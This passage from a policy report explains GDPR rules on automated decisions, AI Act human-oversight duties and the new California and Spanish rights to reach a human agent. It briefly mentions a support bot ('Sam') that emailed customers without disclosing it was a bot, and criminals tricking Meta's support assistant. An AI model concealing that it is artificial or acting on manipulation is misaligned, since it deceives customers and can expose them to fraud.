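Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a score that the country's employment service had developed for its own advisers. The score would estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and help decide what support they received, but the advisers would formally make the final decision. The court sent the case back to a lower court to establish how far the score would determine those decisions. An agency therefore cannot rely on a rule giving staff the final decision if they nearly always follow the score.

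### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what explanation the person is owed

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about how automated assessments must be explained. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained the assessment properly, but the customer then had trouble enforcing the court's order.

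The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the ruling requires the agency to give a person enough information to check that the decision was accurate.

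An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes such information from disclosure.

Telling a customer that an extra €200 a month in income would have led to approval helps with the next application, but it doesn't show whether the original decision was wrong. This is recourse in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense. To contest the decision, the customer also needs to know what income the agency had on file. The GDPR separately entitles people to a copy of their data, so a customer who gets both the explanation and the data can spot a wrong entry.

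### The AI Act's duties of oversight

The GDPR protects the person a decision affects, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act sets requirements for the system. Providers must design systems that the Act defines as "high-risk" so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14 lists five abilities the design should give overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a lender's credit-scoring system.

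| The overseer must be able to | At a lender, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice faults | Knowing that scores are unreliable for people with short credit histories, and noticing if refusals suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing how often colleagues have accepted scores that turned out to be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 80 means that 80 in 100 similar borrowers repay, and that it does not guarantee what this one will do |
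| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approving a loan despite a low score |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halting automatic refusals and sending the applications to staff |

The requirement on automation bias is the weakest, because people can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study of 40 clinicians in which automation bias caused 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

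Under Article 26, the operator must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If the system helps make decisions about people, the operator generally has to tell them so.

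Operators must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That could be too short for someone who discovers an error late. Robodebt recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier. An operator that kept logs for only six months could not reconstruct a decision that old.

The two laws require different things of the human. Baum and Laux point out that lawyers usually read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop if an organisation wants to stay outside its prohibition. Article 14 of the AI Act requires people who can step in, even if the system acts by default. An operator could therefore have excellent oversight under the AI Act while every decision remained solely automated under the GDPR. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues, in light of SCHUFA, that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 even if a trained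 overseer knows about automation bias.

### Which public-facing systems are high-risk

The Act classifies most high-risk systems by their use, in a list called Annex III. The list includes uses that affect the public directly, such as deciding who gets public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls. It also covers recruitment and the management of workers, including systems that allocate work or help end a contract, so the software in the Uber case would probably count as high-risk.

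The list leaves out some systems that can do serious harm. It exempts software that detects financial fraud from the creditworthiness category, so the system that froze the plasterer's account would probably not be high-risk. Social media suspensions are not on the list either, although the Digital Services Act gives users a separate right to appeal. Driverless cars come mainly under vehicle safety law. A fixed rule like Robodebt's might not count as AI, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, since it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

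Answering customers' questions is not on the list, so most customer-service chatbots are subject only to the disclosure duty in Article 50. Providers must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty would have applied to Cursor's "Sam", but it would not have helped Moffatt. A chatbot that decided whether someone qualified for a benefit could still be high-risk, because the classification depends more on a system's purpose than on its form.

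An operator may also argue that a system on the list is not high-risk because a person makes the final decision. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which were open for consultation until June 2026, reject this argument if the person cannot actually overturn the output.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. Its stated reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

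| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| Disclosure that a chatbot is an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

Private companies may never have to make some older systems comply with the high-risk rules. The rules will cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore avoid Articles 14 and 26, though it would still have to obey the GDPR.

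The new regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 but sets no deadline. It weakens a general duty to make sure staff understand AI, so operators now only have to take measures to support staff learning.

The regulation did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed separate amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) sets them out alongside the existing text. Under the proposal, an organisation could treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would make the contract exception much easier to use. The proposal is still under negotiation, and Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

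The UK has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows solely automated decisions by default unless they involve sensitive data, such as health data. People can still get information about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The plasterer's bank could therefore freeze his account automatically without relying on one of the three exceptions, but it would have to give him a way to reach someone who could lift the freeze. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and lets a minister specify what that means. Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* say the Act encourages companies to add token human reviewers.

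### A reviewer who agrees 99 per cent of the time

A hypothetical loan officer has proper training, enough time and full authority to overrule a credit-scoring system. No decision takes effect until she signs it. The system recommends approving or refusing each of 10,000 applications, and she overrules it 100 times.

Her training and authority meet part of the Working Party's test, but Uber's two reviewers also had a formal role and instructions to look beyond the software. A court would ask whether she considers the evidence herself and, after SCHUFA, how strongly she relies on the score. The 99 per cent agreement would probably count against the lender.

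Her overall agreement rate may be misleading, though. Suppose the system recommends refusing 1,000 of the applications. If all 100 of her overrides turn refusals into approvals, she approves one in ten of the applicants the system would have refused. If they all turn approvals into refusals, those 1,000 applicants are still refused. Her agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a court should look at refusals separately.

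Agreement also means little without the system's error rate. If the system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, her 100 overrides could correct every mistake. If it is wrong in 5 per cent, there are 500 mistakes and she has missed at least 400 of them. In general, the share of errors that a reviewer catches cannot exceed

override rate / error rate,

which is 1/5, or 20 per cent, in the second case. To estimate the error rate, the lender could have experts decide a random sample of applications without seeing the system's recommendations.

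Baum and Laux argue that a reviewer who watches without intervening can still provide real oversight if she would have stopped a faulty output. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether she would have. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* says it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human made a decision. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that regulators can see whether an operator has assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor guide to whether the person can really oversee the system.

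An experiment would provide better evidence. The lender could give its loan officers closed files, so that no applicant is harmed, and reverse the system's recommendation in a random selection of them. If the officers refuse 90 per cent of applications when the recommendation is to refuse but only 15 per cent of comparable ones when it is to approve, the recommendation is largely deciding the outcome. If the figures are 55 and 50 per cent, the officers are mostly relying on the files. Some difference is reasonable because an accurate score is useful evidence, and no court has said how large a difference would count as drawing strongly on the score.

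The officers might take more care if they knew it was a test, so the lender would also need records of their ordinary work. These should show how long the officers spend on a file, which documents they open, how often they ask an applicant for more information, and how many applicants they approve after hearing from them. Uber could not provide a comparable figure for its drivers. A court could also check whether managers penalise officers for overruling the system, as UnitedHealth allegedly did with staff who departed from its predictions.

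If the lender proves that the review is real, the applicant loses the protection of Article 22, including the right to have another person look at the decision, even though a careful loan officer can still make a mistake. Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle people to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the decision. It is unlikely to help credit applicants before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and it includes no right to have the decision changed.

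## Laws that give customers a right to reach a human

Article 22 of the GDPR helps people only when a machine has made a serious decision about them. Most people stuck with a chatbot have no such decision to contest. They want to report a missing payment or ask why a bill has doubled, and cannot find anyone to tell. California and Spain have passed laws that let customers of many companies ask for a person, whatever their problem is. Spanish companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, and California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

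### What California's AB 1609 requires

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. It applies to private businesses with gross annual revenue of more than $500 million nationally, and it protects customers whose account address is in California. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a business with only a phone menu, or only an understaffed call centre, has the same duties as one with a chatbot.

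During business hours, customers must be able to ask for a human agent on every channel the company uses for customer service, for example through a menu option or a spoken request. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes or to give the customer a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies may instead return the call within one business hour. Once an agent has answered, the company must try to keep any further wait to 15 minutes and the total wait, including queues for someone more senior, to an hour.

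Business hours are the hours when the company normally staffs its customer service. A company that staffs it ten hours a day, five days a week, meets the definition and leaves 118 of the 168 hours in a week uncovered.

The law also forbids large companies from presenting a chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, the company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial. A company covered by the law could not send customers emails from a bot called "Sam", as Cursor did, without telling them that Sam was a bot.

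The law has broad exceptions. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with state rules for those services. The law's definition of services excludes those with a free version and a paid upgrade, so it probably does not protect Facebook and Instagram users whose accounts Meta has closed. The law covers only private businesses, so it does not help people phoning the Social Security Administration.

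Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. A court can fine a company up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law does not define a single violation. If every stranded customer counts separately, a company that fails 1,000 people could owe

$5,000 + 999 × $10,000 = $9,995,000,

or about 2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. If one badly designed phone menu counts as one violation, the most it could owe is $5,000.

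A company that misses the 15-minute limit has not necessarily broken the law. It meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. It also has a defence if unforeseen circumstances or an emergency, such as a computer outage, prevented it from complying.

### How five minutes became fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January 2026. A union, District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, sponsored it (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, 2026). The union argued that chatbots trap people in loops of scripted answers, which can put their health or income at risk, and that companies are using AI to displace the workers who could help. As at Commonwealth Bank, the union was defending both jobs and customers.

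The version of March 2026 was much stricter than the final law:

| | March 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| **Hours** | 8 am to 6 pm every day | The company's regular customer service hours |
| **Time to reach an agent** | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| **Total time on hold** | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| **Standard** | The company must meet the limits | The company must make a good-faith effort |
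| **Phone line** | Online companies must offer one | Companies without one need not add one |
| **Complaints about access** | The company must have a process for them | No such duty |
| **Fines** | Up to $10,000 per violation, but only for a pattern or practice | Up to $5,000, then $10,000, with no pattern needed |

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the March version of AB 1609 "vastly infeasible", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The coalition argued that time limits would rush agents into mistakes and compromise data security. April amendments changed the bill to a 15-minute limit and a good-faith standard, but the coalition still opposed it in June. Its letter, CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), predicted significant costs and possibly worse service.

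Opponents also said that fixed limits make it harder to deal with urgent calls first. But the law sets only a maximum wait, so a company can still answer a fraud victim before someone asking about a delivery, and offer the second caller an appointment. The enacted law lets the company choose between a wait and an appointment, a choice the April version would have given to the customer.

Internet.Works, a group representing online businesses, objected that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger costly duties towards all of them, and that companies would use help pages and forums instead (letter quoted in California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Customer service chatbots*, 2026). This objection does not apply to the enacted law, because a company gains nothing under it by removing its chatbot. The group also complained that phone calls can be less secure than online tools for checking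 identity, but this mattered much less once companies no longer had to open a phone line.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticised the five-minute version in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It pointed out that demand for customer service fluctuates, which is one of the main reasons companies use chatbots. It also noted that the bill did not require companies to log or report their response times, so the attorney general would have to prove violations from customers' complaints alone.

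Legislators partly addressed the first objection but not the second. The January draft would have required companies to track their own compliance, but the final law does not. A prosecutor would therefore have to show a lack of good faith, possibly without reliable records of how long customers waited. Legislative analysts expected enforcement to cost the state's Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, if the attorney general pursues it.

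Reason Foundation would have preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or a machine. That is closer to what customers want, but a law that relied on figures like Commonwealth Bank's for resolved conversations could reward companies when customers give up. Waiting time is a cruder measure but easier to check, provided that someone records it.

Software companies are already preparing for the law. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. This makes handoffs cheaper for the operator, but also means Zendesk earns more when the bot finishes the conversation.

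### Spain's three-minute standard

Spain's Law 10/2025 covers many more companies and requires more of them. The law, published in the official gazette as *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), applies to suppliers of water, gas and electricity, passenger transport and postal services, whatever their size. It also covers any other company with at least 250 workers, annual turnover above €50 million, or a balance sheet above €43 million. It took effect in December 2025 but gave companies a year to adapt, until 28 December 2026 according to Salvador's *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (2026).

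A company may use a chatbot but not as its only form of customer service. Customers must be able to ask for a person at any point, starting from the main menu. The person has to answer in real time, so a promise to call back does not count. A customer who is dissatisfied with the agent can ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same call. If the company cannot transfer the call within three minutes, it may call back later that working day. It may not cut off a caller because the wait is too long.

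The company must attend to 95 per cent of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. This wording has two possible meanings. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person. Agents answer 80 of them after one minute, 15 after ten minutes and the last five after an hour. If the law means that 95 of the 100 must each wait less than three minutes, the company has failed, because only 80 did. If it means that the average for the quickest 95 must be under three minutes, the company has passed:

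(80 × 1 + 15 × 10) / 95 ≈ 2.4 minutes.

Under either reading, the remaining 5 per cent can wait indefinitely without the company missing the target.

A similar target applies to phone calls. A call counts as answered only if the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person, so a company cannot meet the target just by having a bot pick up at once. The US Social Security Administration counts automated calls without this condition.

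Spain also deals with the problem of proof, which California left open, by requiring the company to prove that it has complied. The company must measure its service every year, hire an accredited outside auditor to check that the measurements are accurate to within 5 per cent, and publish the results on its website. Smaller companies may be able to do this every two years. Breaking the law is a consumer offence, normally a minor one, and consumer authorities can fine the company.

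Banks and telephone companies mainly follow separate rules, which the same law amended. A bank that offers phone or online support must provide a human agent, but it only has to answer calls as quickly as its staff and technology allow. Banks are also exempt from the audits. Telephone companies must eventually provide a person, but their customers have no right to a supervisor.

### Narrower rules in the EU and California

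EU Directive 2023/2673 covers financial contracts that consumers sign at a distance, such as loans and insurance bought online. Since 19 June 2026, national laws implementing it have had to let consumers obtain human intervention when the company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice. The right applies before the contract is signed and, "in justified cases", afterwards. It is part of the rules on explaining the contract, so it is most useful to someone deciding whether to sign.

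On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, with a companion directive. Consumers cannot rely on either until the European Parliament and the member states have agreed on them.

California already had a law for food-delivery platforms. AB 578, which became law in October 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025), requires them to connect customers to a person when an automated system cannot resolve their problem. It also entitles customers to a full refund if their order is wrong or never arrives.

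The three more general laws compare as follows:

| | California AB 1609 | Spain's Law 10/2025 | EU Directive 2023/2673 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The customer asks for an agent during business hours | The customer asks for a person, at any point in the contact | The consumer asks for human intervention when the company uses online tools |
| **Deadline** | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Under 3 minutes for 95 per cent of requests | None |
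| **Sector** | Most private businesses with revenue above $500 million | Basic services, and medium-sized and large companies; separate rules for banks and telephone companies | Financial services sold at a distance |
| **Proof of compliance** | No duty to record or publish waiting times | Burden of proof on the company; published outside audits | Left to national law |
| **Remedy** | Fines, sought only by public prosecutors | Fines by consumer authorities | Left to national law |

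### What customers prefer, and what it costs

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1609 says that AI chatbots are spreading "and everybody hates them". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 88 per cent of respondents preferred to talk to a human, 77 per cent found chatbots frustrating, and only 35 per cent said that chatbots solved their problems effectively.

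In another survey, which a company ran in 2024, 81 per cent of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Within that group, 12 per cent would wait more than five minutes and another 16 per cent would wait 11 minutes or longer. Together, they make up about 23 per cent of everyone surveyed. Most people therefore wanted a human, but apparently not enough to wait more than five minutes. By that measure, Spain's limit matches what customers want better than California's does.

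These answers are about the chatbots people had used by then, and current ones are much better. They are also general preferences, and someone checking a delivery date may feel differently from someone who has lost money. None of the figures show how much more customers would pay for quicker access to a person.

The cost of a time limit depends on the size of the call centre. Suppose 120 callers an hour ask for an agent, at random moments, and each call takes ten minutes. The calls alone would keep 20 agents busy without a break. The standard queueing formula for call centres, called Erlang C, gives the number needed to answer 95 per cent of callers in time, assuming that nobody hangs up:

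| Limit | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 22 |
| 5 minutes | 24 |
| 3 minutes | 25 |

The three-minute limit requires about 14 per cent more agents than the 15-minute one. In a centre with ten times as many calls, it requires only 3 per cent more, roughly 208 agents instead of 202, because random peaks matter less when there are more callers. This is a good reason to set strict limits for large companies and looser ones for small ones.

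The formula assumes that the average number of calls stays the same, and Reason Foundation was right that it doesn't. If calls rise to 144 an hour, 22 agents can answer only 132, so the queue grows by 12 callers an hour. After about an hour, new callers wait more than five minutes, and after nearly three hours they wait more than 15. A company therefore has time to call in extra staff under a 15-minute limit, but hardly any under a five-minute limit. Appointments also help by moving some of the work to a quieter hour.

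The number of people who ask for an agent affects the cost far more than the time limit does. If a clearly marked button doubles the requests, the company needs nearly twice as many agents under any of the three limits. The company can limit requests by making the button hard to find, which both laws restrict, or with a chatbot that solves more problems. A right to a human could therefore give companies a reason to improve their chatbots.

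### A customer with an empty account

In an invented case, a bus driver in Sacramento opens her banking app at seven on a Friday evening and finds that someone has transferred all $8,300 out of her account. She tells the chatbot, which replies that an agent will be with her shortly. After 14 minutes the chat times out. She starts again, and the same thing happens.

Her bank is large enough for AB 1609 to apply, but it staffs customer service only from eight to six on weekdays, so the law does not help her until Monday. If she asks again at 8:05 on Monday morning, the bank must try to connect her by 8:20 or give her an appointment no later than 8:05 on Tuesday. Promising again that someone will come "shortly" does not meet either requirement.

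If the bank's software treats each new chat as a new request, its records will show no wait longer than 14 minutes, however many times the customer tries. To measure her full wait, the bank would have to count from her first request of the morning until an agent answers.

The customer can report the bank to a prosecutor, but she cannot sue under AB 1609 and would not receive the money from any fine. The bank could argue that its system was reasonable but had broken down. That would be plausible if handoffs to a human had failed for one morning, but much less so if they had been failing for weeks.

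Her claim to the money falls under a different law, the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A bank generally has ten business days to investigate an unauthorised transfer once the customer reports it, and customers who report late can lose more of their money. Reaching a person quickly matters mainly because it lets her report the transfer and stop further payments.

If she lived in Madrid, her bank could not leave her with only a chatbot, and a bot that endlessly promises a person has much the same effect as offering no person. But Spain's strictest rules, including the three-minute standard, would not cover her, despite her urgent need, because banks have separate rules. She would have to make a formal complaint in writing, and the bank would usually have a month to decide, or less for a dispute about a payment. If an electricity company had taken the money by mistake, she would have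 been entitled to a person within about three minutes, a supervisor on request and an answer within five days.

The EU directive might also help a customer whose bank account has been emptied by a thief, since hers looks like a justified case for human intervention, but the directive sets no deadline. Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover the theft, because it was not a decision by the bank, but it might cover an automatic refusal to refund her.

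### When the agent cannot change the decision

AB 1609 defines an agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the company, including a contractor. The definition does not specify what the agent is allowed to do, so the call-centre employee at the plasterer's bank would qualify.

The agent in Sacramento might see the transfer, agree that it looks like theft and explain that only the fraud team can return the money. If the fraud team takes no calls, the agent can only pass on a note. The bank would have complied with AB 1609, because it connected the customer within 15 minutes and kept her total wait under an hour, but she would still not have her money back. Moffatt had a similar experience with Air Canada.

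Spain's right to a supervisor makes customers more likely to reach somebody with authority, but the law does not guarantee that the supervisor has any. The law's deadlines for answers may be more useful. Most companies must resolve a complaint within 15 working days, and answer one about a wrongful charge within five days. They must give specific reasons if they refuse, and they cannot close a case just because time has run out. These duties fall on the company, so it cannot use the phone agent's lack of permission as an excuse. It can still refuse, but the customer can then take its reasons to a consumer body or a court.

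California's food-delivery law goes further and requires a refund if the food never arrives. That works because a missing meal is fairly easy to establish. It is harder for a bank to establish that a transfer was unauthorised, because some people who report a theft are lying.

Giving every agent the power to return money would also attract criminals, who could try to trick a call-centre employee as they tricked Meta's support assistant. It would be safer to let the first agent take only actions that the bank can easily reverse. The agent could block further transfers at once, open a dispute that the fraud team must decide by a fixed date, and tell the bus driver that date.
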